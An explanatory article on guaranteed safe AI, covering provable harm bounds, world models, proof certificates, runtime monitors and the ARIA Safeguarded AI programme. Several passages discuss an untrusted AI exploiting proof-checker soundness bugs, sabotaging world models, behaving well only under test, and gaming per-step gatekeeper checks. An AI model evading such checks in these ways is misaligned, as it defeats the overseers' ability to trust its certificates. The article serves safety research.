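# Guaranteed safe AI as an intermediate goal: systems with provable bounds on harm

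## What are guaranteed safe AI and a waystation?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a mathematically guaranteed upper bound on the probability that they cause some specified harm. A proof or comparable argument supports the bound, which holds relative to an explicit mathematical model of the system's surroundings. The proposals draw on formal methods, the branch of computer science in which engineers prove that a chip or program meets its specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gave the family its name. The paper's 17 authors include the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

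A waystation is an intermediate milestone, pursued first because the final goal is easier to reach from there. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) used the word for stages that a plan for surviving advanced AI might pass through, and suggested that guaranteed safe AI could be seen as aiming at one of them. How useful this suggestion is depends on what comes before and after the milestone, and Carlsmith's essay includes a simple model of both.

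### Carlsmith's model

Carlsmith writes about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop them. He places the power of AI systems on a single scale. Every developer has a *capability frontier*, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed, and a *safety range*, all systems up to the most powerful it can build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Carlsmith calls this a toy model, since real capability has many dimensions and safety comes in degrees, but he thinks it works for any fixed standard of safety, such as a given probability of failure.

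Three "security factors" help keep the frontier within the range. Safety progress widens the range, for instance through better control of an AI system's motives, tighter limits on what it can do, or a world that is harder to attack. Risk evaluation, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities, locates the frontier and the edge of the range and forecasts where the next step will put them. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back when continuing would be unsafe, whether through a company's own caution, an agreement or a law. Carlsmith compares the process to an expedition into a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. Safety progress is the lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is the flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. But many developers are advancing at once, and one developer's caution does not bind the rest. Each may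 take larger risks for fear that another will get ahead.

Carlsmith accepts two end states, though he prefers the first. In "victory", people avoid loss of control and gain the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In "costly non-failure", they avoid loss of control but give up some of those benefits.

Waystations are milestones other than these end states that can still serve as key goals for present planning. After reaching one, people must still plot a route to victory or to costly non-failure. Carlsmith therefore says that a good waystation "makes it clear why the path becomes much easier from there". A milestone as hard to reach as the goal itself would presumably be a poor waystation too, though he does not say so explicitly.

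Carlsmith names several candidate milestones, one of which is, in full, "Some new ability to formally verify the safety properties of our AI systems." A footnote to that line adds that "we might view" guaranteed safe AI, along with similar work, as aiming at milestones of this sort. The essay doesn't discuss the agenda by name again, and its only remark on provable safety in general is a warning against putting too much into it. So the reading is Carlsmith's own, and he offers it tentatively. It also doesn't quite fit how David Dalrymple and colleagues describe their work, which they present as a family of engineering strategies for solving the AI safety problem "in general", not as a milestone. The agenda's literature does sometimes use the language of milestones, but mostly in Dalrymple's own writings.

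### Two versions of the milestone

"Some new ability to formally verify" leaves open what the world would look like on arrival, and two quite different pictures fit.

In version (a), society gains the ability to prove bounds on the behaviour of AI systems, but nobody has to use it. In Carlsmith's terms, this ability is safety progress, because a developer who can prove a bound can safely deploy systems that would otherwise be too risky. It is also risk evaluation, because the bound measures the danger. Carlsmith notes that making systems safe and understanding when they are safe are closely tied.

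In version (b), superhuman AI runs, for a limited period, only inside systems with such bounds. This version comes from *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. Dalrymple imagines the leading players committing to this restriction while they end the *acute risk period*, the time during which unsafe advanced AI built by anyone could cause a global catastrophe. The guaranteed systems would help to end it by defending people against rogue AIs. He wanted the process to take less than 15 years, after which it would be safe to release the full potential of superhuman AI agents. Version (b) therefore includes version (a) and adds a large amount of capability restraint, which a proof technique cannot supply.

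In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Chris Leong proposes the term "endgame" for a situation in which AI poses almost no existential risk, either permanently or for as long as people need to plan the future carefully. Leong notes that only some waystations are endgames. Version (a) is not one, because a reckless developer can ignore the tools. Version (b) would lead to one if it were completed as planned.

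The ARIA programme that proposed version (b) no longer follows it, though the argument for version (b) does not depend on who funds it. In the second version of *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, judges that timely international agreement on a "gatekeeper" workflow has become less likely. This workflow lets an autonomous AI act only after a proof of its safety bound. The programme now works on faster and broader verification and on making society more resilient, which is close to version (a).

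### Where the agenda came from

Formal verification long predates the worry about advanced AI. Chip designers use it routinely, and one research group proved that seL4, a complete operating-system kernel, meets its formal specification. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites seL4 as a success. It contrasts ordinary software, which is correct or incorrect relative to a fixed, known model of the machine it runs on, with robots and other AI systems that act in surroundings their designers know only in part.

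*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) turned this into a research plan. It describes verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model *S* of the system, a model *E* of its environment, and a property *Φ* that the system should have. The verifier checks whether *S* satisfies *Φ* in *E*. If the answer is no, it usually gives a counterexample, which is a run of the system that ends in a violation. If the answer is yes, some tools also give a proof. For a self-driving car, *Φ* might be that the car, while moving, keeps a minimum distance from every other object. This property is easy to state, but *S* and *E* are harder to specify. In rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list all the variables that *E* should contain, and the neural network inside *S* has been trained on millions of examples and may keep changing as it learns.

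A second line of work aimed to automate proofs, because verifying software by hand takes too much effort to be practical for AI systems at scale. *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (Szegedy, 2020) proposed autoformalization, in which AI systems translate ordinary mathematical text into statements a machine can check. Szegedy wanted to develop general reasoning ability in mathematics and computer science, and turned to safety later, when he joined the 2024 paper. This part of the agenda has moved fastest. In slides for the Topos Institute (2026), a speaker who runs a mathematics programme at the US defence research agency DARPA called the progress of 2025 "amazing" and listed a project on the prime number theorem that autoformalization had completed. The speaker also noted that humans still checked and corrected translations, and listed checking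 whether a formal statement means the same as the informal one as an open challenge.

The plan to use proofs against catastrophic risk took shape in 2022 and 2023. In December 2022 Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, published *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a sketch of an AI system that would help people end the acute risk period without creating worse risks of its own. The design separates learning a model of the world, planning against that model, and acting, which a single neural network might otherwise do together. Dalrymple called the system a "stop-gap" that would hold off catastrophe while people worked out the harder philosophical questions of alignment, and he thought its founders might limit the top-level system to some number of decades. This was the waystation idea, though not under that name, more than two years before Carlsmith's footnote. Dalrymple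 has since marked the draft as largely outdated and points readers to the ARIA document.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, went further and called their approach the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. They build on *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a given specification, and they want hardware that can run nothing else. Their central argument is that people can accept a proof from an AI they do not trust, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and checking a proof takes little computation even when finding it was very hard. The argument is sound, but a valid proof shows only that its conclusion follows from its premises. An untrustworthy AI could still provide a valid proof of a statement that leaves out the harm people care about.

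Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple compared their agendas at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and found much in common. They credit the meeting as a main cause of the joint paper of May 2024. Dalrymple and colleagues do not claim that the structure it describes is new, and they trace it as far back as the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961. They added a name, a definition, and scales for grading how much safety an approach would deliver.

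### The definition

A guaranteed safe AI system, under their Definition 3.1, has a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable and how probable unacceptable effects are allowed to be. It should express society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The *verifier* provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The world model should cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err toward including too many possibilities so that the proof does not miss a real one.

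The definition includes a world model because harm lies in outcomes. Without one, it is possible to prove only which outputs follow which inputs, such as that a small change to an image will not change the label a classifier gives it. Such a proof does not show whether people will be injured. The definition does not restrict how the AI system was made or require that anyone understand its inner workings.

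An appendix to the paper formalizes this. A policy *π* is a rule that gives, for every history of observations and actions, the probabilities of the system's next action. A world model *m* gives, for every state of the world and every action, a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. It uses a set because some uncertainties are Knightian, meaning that the modeller has no basis for assigning them probabilities, and the guarantee must hold for every member of the set. A specification *ψ* assigns to each pair (*π*, *m*) a number between 0 and 1, for example the probability of a certain harm, so a policy has no safety value without a world model. The verifier *V* computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range, say below 0.0001.

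The definition is looser than the name suggests. Besides proofs and probability bounds, it allows "asymptotic" guarantees, under which an estimate approaches the truth as computing time grows. Such a guarantee need not establish how far off the estimate is when someone has to decide whether to deploy the system. Dalrymple and colleagues accordingly place strong guarantees higher on their scale for verifiers, at methods that can quantify after a finite time how much they have left unchecked, or that yield a true upper bound. Either version of the milestone needs these stronger guarantees.

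### Proof compared with testing

The usual way to assess an AI system is to test it, but a clean test record only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a self-driving car has the same small chance *p* of failing in every mile, independently of the other miles. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a million miles without a failure, an engineer can rule out, at 95% confidence, every value of *p* that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.000003, so the record only supports a failure rate below about 3 per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same example and write that the rate is "probably" less than one in a million. That holds at only about 63% confidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of a clean record.

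For rare disasters, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used this formula to calculate how far autonomous cars must drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than American drivers do, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

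Even that result holds only while conditions stay as they were during the test. Human drivers may begin to cut in more aggressively once they are used to autonomous cars, and the million test miles would then be poor evidence about the next million. Phil Koopman, in the mailing-list exchange *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), called the RAND calculation dated and said that much later work had explored its limits, which he treats as threats to any conclusion that such vehicles are acceptably safe. The assumption of unchanged conditions is even weaker for general-purpose AI. Users deliberately search for inputs that testers missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet people found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also detect features peculiar to the test and behave well only when it is being tested.

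Formal verification proves a claim about all cases at once instead of testing a sample. For example, writing two even numbers as 2*a* and 2*b* shows that their sum is 2(*a* + *b*), so the sum of every such pair is even. Dalrymple draws the same contrast for AI. An evaluation takes a finite set of questions and estimates how often the answers are unsafe. He would prefer a statement that, for every starting condition *C* in an infinite family *I* of plausible ones, the probability that events take an unsafe course is at most *p* percent. Sampling cannot establish this because it tests only finitely many conditions.

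Dalrymple and colleagues support the case for theory with the history of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper understanding of civil engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because bridge engineers succeeded through theory, measurement and generous safety margins, and seldom used formal proof.

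"Provably bounded", then, means that a named risk has a proved ceiling within a model. The ceiling is rarely zero. Dalrymple's sample specification requires the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing to stay below one in 10,000. If 10,000 deployments were each at that ceiling, about one on average would harm someone. Harms that the specification does not name have no ceiling. Errors in the model also weaken the guarantee, sometimes by an amount that can be calculated. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong at each of *n* steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With an error chance of one in 10,000 and a thousand steps, that is about 90%.

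## How is a safety guarantee produced, step by step?

The first ARIA thesis contains a fairly detailed plan for producing such a bound, called the gatekeeper workflow. In Dalrymple's plan, developers make several copies of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) and train each copy further for a different job. Some copies help people describe the world and define what counts as safe. Another becomes the autonomous system that will do the actual work, and another searches for a proof that this system is safe enough. A small conventional program checks the proof, and the system can be used only if the proof passes.

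### From a frontier model to a proved system

Work begins with the world model and the specification. For a controller that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, one of the applications Dalrymple had in mind, engineers would have to describe how demand varies, how power lines fail and how the grid responds to each command. The people affected would have to agree on how much risk they accept. AI systems help with both tasks. One discusses risks and benefits with groups of stakeholders and turns the results into proposed pieces of the specification. Another works with scientists to propose pieces of the world model, and others extract pieces of the model from scientific papers and data. The proposals go into a shared repository as "patches", much as programmers submit changes to code, and people review every patch. Dalrymple limits the AI systems at this stage to roughly human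 level, presumably so that the reviewers can still judge their proposals.

The review matters because every later step takes the world model as given. Dalrymple calls the audited models a "root of trust" for the system's certification, so people must be able to read the language of these models. The language must also be precise enough for proofs. He wanted a general language in which models from different fields fit together, rather than a list of every kind of thing in the world compiled by programmers. For example, a lockdown in a model of an epidemic would change the demand in a model of the grid.

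Next, developers train the controller using a variant of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards over many trials. They train for verifiability as well as performance. When the verifier finds conditions under which the controller breaks the specification, developers add those conditions to the training data. They may also simplify the neural network by pruning some of its connections or by training a smaller network to imitate it. In a later revision by Dalrymple, the verifier can also block unsafe actions during training, so that the controller does not waste time exploring them.

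A separate AI system then searches for a proof certificate, which must establish the agreed bound for every starting condition in the model. If the checker rejects it, the software returns a counterexample or an error message, and training or search resumes. If the checker accepts it, people still have to make a "go/no-go" decision by weighing the proved risk against the expected benefits.

### Why an untrusted AI can do the search

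The search is the hardest part, and Dalrymple gives it to AI systems that may be far more intelligent than people and whose motives nobody has verified. He can do this because a certificate makes it possible to check a result without trusting the system that found it. He takes the idea from *certifying algorithms*, programs that attach enough information to each answer for a very simple second program to confirm it. Suppose a program reports that 8,051 is not prime. A reader who distrusts the program would have to try many possible divisors. If the program adds that 8,051 = 83 × 97, the reader can confirm the answer with one multiplication.

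Safety certificates are much longer, but Tegmark and Omohundro argued that here too people need to trust only the checker. Dalrymple and colleagues put the checker's size at a few hundred lines of human-written code. People have to understand that code, but not the proof.

All this relies on the checker being correct, and recent experience with Lean shows that even careful checkers have bugs. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which a small "kernel" checks every proof. Lean (2026) hosts independently written kernels, because a disagreement between two of them can expose a bug that neither would reveal alone. In July 2026, the developers fixed two soundness bugs within a week. Such bugs let a checker accept a proof of a false statement. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model. It did little damage. According to Lean's release notes, an attacker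 in a position to use it already had blunter methods, and the recommended way to check possibly dishonest proofs was unaffected.

The second bug, which Ramana Kumar discovered, did affect the recommended method. A malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but according to Lean, Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda at the same time. The developers of both checkers have fixed these bugs, but a powerful AI under pressure to produce certificates might well find the next one, and that may be easier than finding a real proof. Dalrymple proposes verifying the checker itself, which is feasible because it is so small.

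Even if the checker is correct, the proof is about a mathematical function, and the software the grid operator runs may not compute that function exactly. Dalrymple listed a tool to address this as a "stretch goal". It would turn a verified neural network into a program, with high assurance that the program computes exactly the verified function.

He was also unsure whether AI systems would find enough true proofs. The later revision therefore allows a weaker kind of certificate, a record of a randomised calculation that estimates the risk. A program would check that the random numbers came from a verifiable public source and that each step followed the rules. This prevents an AI from choosing random numbers that favour a particular result, but the result is still an estimate, only as accurate as the calculation method guarantees.

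### A specification of harm

In slightly simplified notation, Dalrymple's sample limit on the harm that an AI system adds to the world requires that

P( ∃*v*: Harmed(*v*, *W*(AI, *ω*)) and not Harmed(*v*, *W*(nothing, *ω*)) ) < 0.0001

The symbol *ω* stands for everything the model leaves to chance, such as the weather and equipment faults. Given a controller and a particular *ω*, the world model *W* produces a complete course of events. The formula compares two runs of the model with the *same* *ω*, one with the AI in charge and one with a controller that does nothing. "∃*v*" means "there is at least one person *v*", so the condition in brackets is true if at least one person is harmed in the first run but unharmed in the second. *P* is the probability of this over all possible values of *ω*.

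Suppose a storm brings down a line on the electricity grid and a patient at home loses power to a ventilator. If this happens in both runs, it does not count against the AI. If the AI overloads a line and causes a blackout that would not otherwise have happened, anyone hurt in the blackout counts. Anyone hurt because the AI rerouted power during a storm also counts, even if the rerouting saved a hundred others, because the formula does not subtract benefits from harms.

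The condition is also equally true whether the AI harms one person or a million, so anyone worried about catastrophes would want a second, much lower limit for large numbers of victims. "Nothing" needs a definition too. If it means that the present human operators stay in control, the AI is compared with them. If it means that nobody controls the grid at all, most blackouts would have happened anyway, and the formula would attribute very few to the AI. Someone also has to define "harmed" and justify the figure of 0.0001, and neither is a mathematical problem.

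### A complete example

A much simpler system can show what a certificate looks like. Suppose a controller manages a reserve of *k* units. At each step the reserve falls by one unit with probability *q* and otherwise rises by one. Engineers know only that *q* lies between 0 and 0.4 and may change from one step to the next. The system fails if the reserve ever reaches 0.

The *world model* is this rule for how the reserve moves, together with the whole range of values for *q*. The uncertainty about *q* is Knightian, so the guarantee has to hold for every value in the range. The *specification* is that the probability of ever reaching 0 must be below 0.0001. It is simpler than Dalrymple's formula because it does not compare the outcome with a second run. The *certificate* is the function

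*V*(*k*) = (2/3)ᵏ

which works as a danger score. An empty reserve has a score of 1, and each additional unit cuts the score by a third.

The checker first has to confirm that the score never rises on average. From *k* units, the reserve moves to *k* − 1 with probability *q* and to *k* + 1 with probability 1 − *q*. The expected score after one step is therefore

*q* · (2/3)ᵏ⁻¹ + (1 − *q*) · (2/3)ᵏ⁺¹ = (2/3)ᵏ · [ (3/2)*q* + (2/3)(1 − *q*) ] = *V*(*k*) · [ 2/3 + (5/6)*q* ]

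The last bracket equals 1 when *q* is 0.4 and is smaller for every lower *q*. So for any *q* the model allows, the expected next score is at most the current score. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *supermartingale*.

To bound the probability of failure, we stop the process if the reserve runs out, so that the score then stays at 1. The expected score cannot rise at any step, so after *n* steps it is at most its starting value, (2/3)ᵏ. Runs that have failed by then have a score of 1, and no run has a negative score, so the expected score is at least the probability of failure within *n* steps. That probability is therefore at most (2/3)ᵏ. This is true for every *n*, so the probability of *ever* failing is also at most (2/3)ᵏ.

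The system needs at least 23 units at the start to meet the limit of 0.0001, because the bound is (2/3)²³ ≈ 0.000089 with 23 units and about 0.00013 with 22. A better proof could not show that 22 units are enough, because if *q* is 0.4 at every step, the chance of failure from *k* units is exactly (2/3)ᵏ. In more complicated systems, a certificate often gives a looser bound, so a failed proof may mean only that nobody has found the right certificate.

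Now suppose the engineers were wrong and *q* is really 0.45. For a constant *q* below one half, the chance of ever running out is (*q*/(1 − *q*))ᵏ, a standard result from the gambler's ruin problem. With 23 units, this is (9/11)²³, or about 1%, roughly a hundred times the limit. The proof is still valid, and any checker would still accept it. To meet the limit with *q* up to 0.45, the engineers would need 46 units, twice as many. If *q* were 0.5, a reserve of any size would eventually run out.

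A runtime monitor could catch some of this. Under the original model, the chance that a reserve of 23 units ever falls to 10 is at most (2/3)¹³, about 0.5%, so an alarm at 10 units would seldom go off if the model were right. Because the reserve moves one unit at a time, it must pass 10 before it runs out, so the alarm would precede every failure, leaving 10 units to act with. Dalrymple recommends such monitoring even for a controller with a complete proof, to detect when the real environment differs from the model in ways that could affect safety.

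### Letting a machine find the certificate

A person can guess *V* in the reserve example, but this is harder for robots and vehicles, whose states take many numbers to describe and whose controllers may be neural networks. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) is the source of one of the certificate types on Dalrymple's list. The goal is a controller that reaches a target region while avoiding an unsafe region, with a probability of at least *p*. The certificate is again a score *V* over states. It must never be negative, must be at most 1 wherever the system may start, and must be at least 1/(1 − *p*) in every unsafe state. Outside the target region, it must also fall on average by at least some fixed amount at each step, except where it is already above 1/(1 − *p*).

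These conditions generalise the reserve example. Dividing its score by the starting value (2/3)²³ gives a score of 1 at the start and about 11,200 at failure. For *p* = 0.9999, the score at failure must be at least 1/(1 − *p*) = 10,000, so a starting reserve of 23 units is enough. With 22 units, the score at failure would be only about 7,500. Requiring the score to fall guarantees that the system reaches the target. If the only aim is to avoid failure, as with the reserve, it is enough that the score does not rise.

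Žikelić and colleagues train two neural networks together, one for the controller and one for *V*. A verifier divides the state space into a grid and checks the conditions at each grid point. A violation could lie between points, so the verifier computes how quickly the networks' outputs can change and requires a margin at each point large enough to cover the gaps. If a condition fails, the verifier adds the counterexample to the training data and the loop repeats until the verifier accepts the result or three hours have passed.

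They tried this on three small simulated tasks, and the highest probabilities they could verify were 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum and 90.4% for steering around obstacles. A second experiment suggests that a controller trained without verification in mind may have no certificate to find. They took controllers that had received only brief ordinary training and looked for certificates without changing the controllers, which failed on all three tasks. When they let the controller change along with the certificate, they succeeded on two of the three, verifying probabilities of 96.7% and 80.9%.

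The method works, but a verified 90% still allows one failure in ten, a thousand times the risk in Dalrymple's sample specification. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points along each dimension, two dimensions need 10,000 points and ten need 10²⁰. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) jointly trains controllers and certificates for systems that change continuously under random disturbances, and *VeRecycle* (2025) addresses how to reclaim guarantees from an old certificate after the system has changed. But these are small controllers, and proving properties of the neural networks behind today's general-purpose AI is much harder.

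### Proof before deployment and proof during operation

The proof described so far covers the whole controller before anyone uses it. The controller then needs no further checks while it runs, but the proof has to deal with every situation that could arise. Developers can instead have each action checked just before the system takes it, so that the check covers only the present state and what could follow from it. Dalrymple notes that this can be especially useful when checking all the cases in advance would take exponentially more computation. However, the check has to be fast, and the system needs a safe fallback for when an action fails the check.

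Engineers have long used a design of this kind, the *Simplex architecture*, originally to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller only has to maintain or recover safety when the monitor's checks no longer justify relying on the high-performance controller. It doesn't have to do the job well. A self-driving car's backup controller, for instance, might only be able to pull over and stop.

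In the classical design, engineers have to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe, which can be difficult. The thesis cites a variant that doesn't need this proof, described in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021; CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment). In this variant, the backup controller may also be a neural network and may even be wrong, since only a third component, the decision module, has to be correct.

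The decision module always stores a *permanently safe* sequence of commands. If the system carries out this finite list and then repeats the last command forever, it stays within its permitted limits at every step, under any disturbance the model allows. For example, a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site and stay there. A group of aeroplanes, which cannot stop in mid-air, could fly in circles that do not cross.

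At each step, the main controller proposes a command, and the backup controller extends it into a full sequence that begins with that command. The decision module checks whether the sequence is permanently safe from the current state. If it is, the module replaces the stored sequence with it; if the check fails or takes too long, the module keeps the old one. It then carries out the first command of the stored sequence and keeps the rest for the next step. The main controller's command therefore takes effect only if there is a proven way to recover afterwards.

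Mehmood and colleagues prove by induction that this keeps the system in permitted states, whatever the two controllers output. The system starts with a permanently safe sequence of commands in store. Suppose it still has one at some later step. If the decision module replaces that sequence, the replacement has passed the check, so it is also permanently safe. Carrying out the first command of the stored sequence leads to a permitted state, and the remaining commands are permanently safe from there, because the full sequence was safe under every allowed disturbance. The system therefore has a permanently safe sequence at the next step too, and the same argument applies again.

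A decision module that rejected every proposal would be just as safe, but it would leave the aeroplanes circling indefinitely. Mehmood and colleagues therefore add a second theorem, which shows that the main controller keeps full control if all its commands leave some way to recover, the backup controller always finds such a way when one exists, and the decision module accepts every sequence that is in fact permanently safe.

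They tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards one another across a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which its makers had mostly analysed with two aircraft at a time. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other. Under the black-box design, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the black-box design kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The black-box design also interfered less when less intervention was needed, so aircraft stayed closer to their intended routes. With four aircraft, it forced a separation of only 1,600 feet, compared with 5,342 feet for the networks alone. These results depend on an accurate flight model, and the decision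 module checked the aircraft's future paths by simulating them in that same model.

The backup also limits what the main controller can do. In the classical design, engineers certify a region of states from which the backup can recover. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that if this region is small, the monitor has to take control from the main controller early and often. They enlarge the region by preparing several backup controllers for a mobile robot and switching between them. For autonomous vehicles, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a backup that satisfies fewer safety rules under weaker assumptions about the surroundings, so that it still works when a runtime monitor finds that the main assumptions have failed.

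If the check gives only a probability of safety, the small risks from each action add up. Mehmood and colleagues avoid this by requiring recovery under *every* disturbance in the model. Dalrymple's description requires only that the backup controller be "very likely" to succeed, so risk can accumulate. Žikelić and colleagues criticise some earlier safety filters for this, since it makes the guarantee useless over long periods. For example, a controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 actions a day. To keep the sum of the risks below 0.0001 per day, each action would have to carry a risk of about one in a billion.

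The reserve example shows how badly a step-by-step check can fail. Suppose an AI may withdraw units for other purposes, and the gatekeeper allows any withdrawal that leaves at least 23, because a reserve of 23 units has a failure chance below 0.0001 if there are no further withdrawals. An AI that withdraws each surplus unit as soon as it appears passes every check, but keeps the reserve at 23 or below forever. If *q* is 0.4, a run of falls long enough to empty the reserve is then certain to happen eventually.

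To prevent this, the gatekeeper has to limit the total risk over the whole period of operation. For example, it could require at least 29 units at the start and allow ten withdrawals in total, each leaving at least 29. The start and the ten withdrawals each add at most (2/3)²⁹ to the chance of failure, so the total is at most 11 × (2/3)²⁹, or about 0.000086, which meets the limit.

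## How accurate must the world model be?

A world model can be vague and still support a guarantee, but it must not rule out harmful events that can happen. Ammann (2025), in the essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature is below 50 degrees, which is inexact but may still be true. In formal methods, a model is *sound* if everything that follows from it is true, and *complete* if everything true follows from it. A guarantee requires soundness but not completeness. The usual way to achieve soundness is to use a *sound overapproximation*, a model that includes every real possibility along with some that never occur. The model in the reserve example was unsound because the true value of *q* lay outside the assumed range, but the proof still succeeded.

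### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on six levels by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit model; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the code | A chatbot that its developer has only tested |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | A neural network that predicts the next frames of a driving video |
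| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have made | A network that proposes models of an epidemic and gives due weight to the published ones |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that experts have audited in full | A grid model in which engineers have reviewed every component |
| 4 | Models that someone has formally proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | A circuit model proved to include everything the transistors can do |
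| 5 | No model; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that a program never issues two conflicting commands, whatever its inputs |

A *probabilistic causal model* describes how each quantity depends on its causes and on chance, so it can predict what would happen if someone intervened.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that some of these approaches qualify as guaranteed safe AI, some may qualify depending on the details, and some fail. They consider Level 0 inadequate because it leaves developers with only tests. They also distrust simulators that nobody can inspect, because many machine-learned models are confidently wrong in new situations. Every construction method they propose aims for Level 2 or higher.

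Level 5 is the safest, but few important properties hold in all possible worlds. Whether a drug harms a patient depends on the patient's body, and no proof can cover every imaginable physiology. But a single system can mix levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest Level 5 for a system's sensors and a weaker level for its interactions with society.

### Four ways to build one

Engineers write world models by hand when they know or control the surroundings, as they have for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and scientists do the same for epidemics and particle collisions. Writing a model by hand makes its assumptions easiest to see. Dalrymple and colleagues rate these models at Level 4 or 5, which seems generous for an epidemic simulator, since nobody has derived its contact rates from physics. They concede that handwritten models of human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem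 may never be accurate enough.

A language model can instead write most of the world model as a *probabilistic program*, which is code that includes random draws, and experts can read and correct it. The method reaches Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly the experts audit the program. Dalrymple and colleagues expect accurate prediction to be the main difficulty. Experts will probably also find it easier to catch a wrong line than a missing one. Ammann wants narrow AI systems to assist the experts without replacing them, because full automation would expose the world model to the AI's mistakes, or to deliberate sabotage by a misaligned AI.

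A third method, *Bayesian induction*, learns a distribution over theories from data. Each theory starts with a prior weight. The modeller multiplies this weight by the probability that the theory gave to the observed data, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. When theories with substantial weight disagree, the combined prediction becomes less confident, whereas a single learned model often remains too confident. The exact calculation is usually intractable, so researchers approximate it by training a neural network to sample theories in proportion to their weights, or by running many weighted samples in parallel. More computation should bring the approximation closer to the correct weights. If the method succeeds, the world model would reach Level 2, or Level 4 if it passes further checks.

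The most ambitious method starts from the laws of physics and builds simpler models on top of them. Each comes with a proof that it includes everything the more detailed model beneath it allows, much as science describes fluids in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. Physics is unfinished, but quantum gravity appears irrelevant to today's AI systems, and the specification can require the system to stay within conditions where known theories are accurate. The computation would be immense. Physics alone also can't determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on what human cells contain, which someone has to measure.

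Useful abstractions do not have to start at that depth. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the paddle's soft rubber, but approximating it with three extra springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most humans. As Ammann notes, nobody has certified an error bound for the springs, so the robot is better evidence that approximate models can produce good performance than that they can support guarantees.

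### People as sets of possible behaviour

Many important systems include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable, and point out that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose treating human behaviour as a case of Knightian uncertainty. The world model specifies a set of possible behaviours for each person, without predicting which will occur, and the verifier must prove that the system is safe for all of them.

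Suppose a car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and a pedestrian is standing 2 metres from its path. The specification requires the car to be able to stop before the pedestrian could step in front of it. Ignoring reaction time, the permitted speed depends on the set:

- If the set includes every movement up to a brisk walk of 1.6 metres per second, the pedestrian needs at least 1.25 seconds, so the car may drive at 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h.
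- If the set includes running at 4 metres per second, the car has half a second and may drive at about 14 km/h.
- If the set includes sprinting at 8 metres per second, the limit drops to about 7 km/h.

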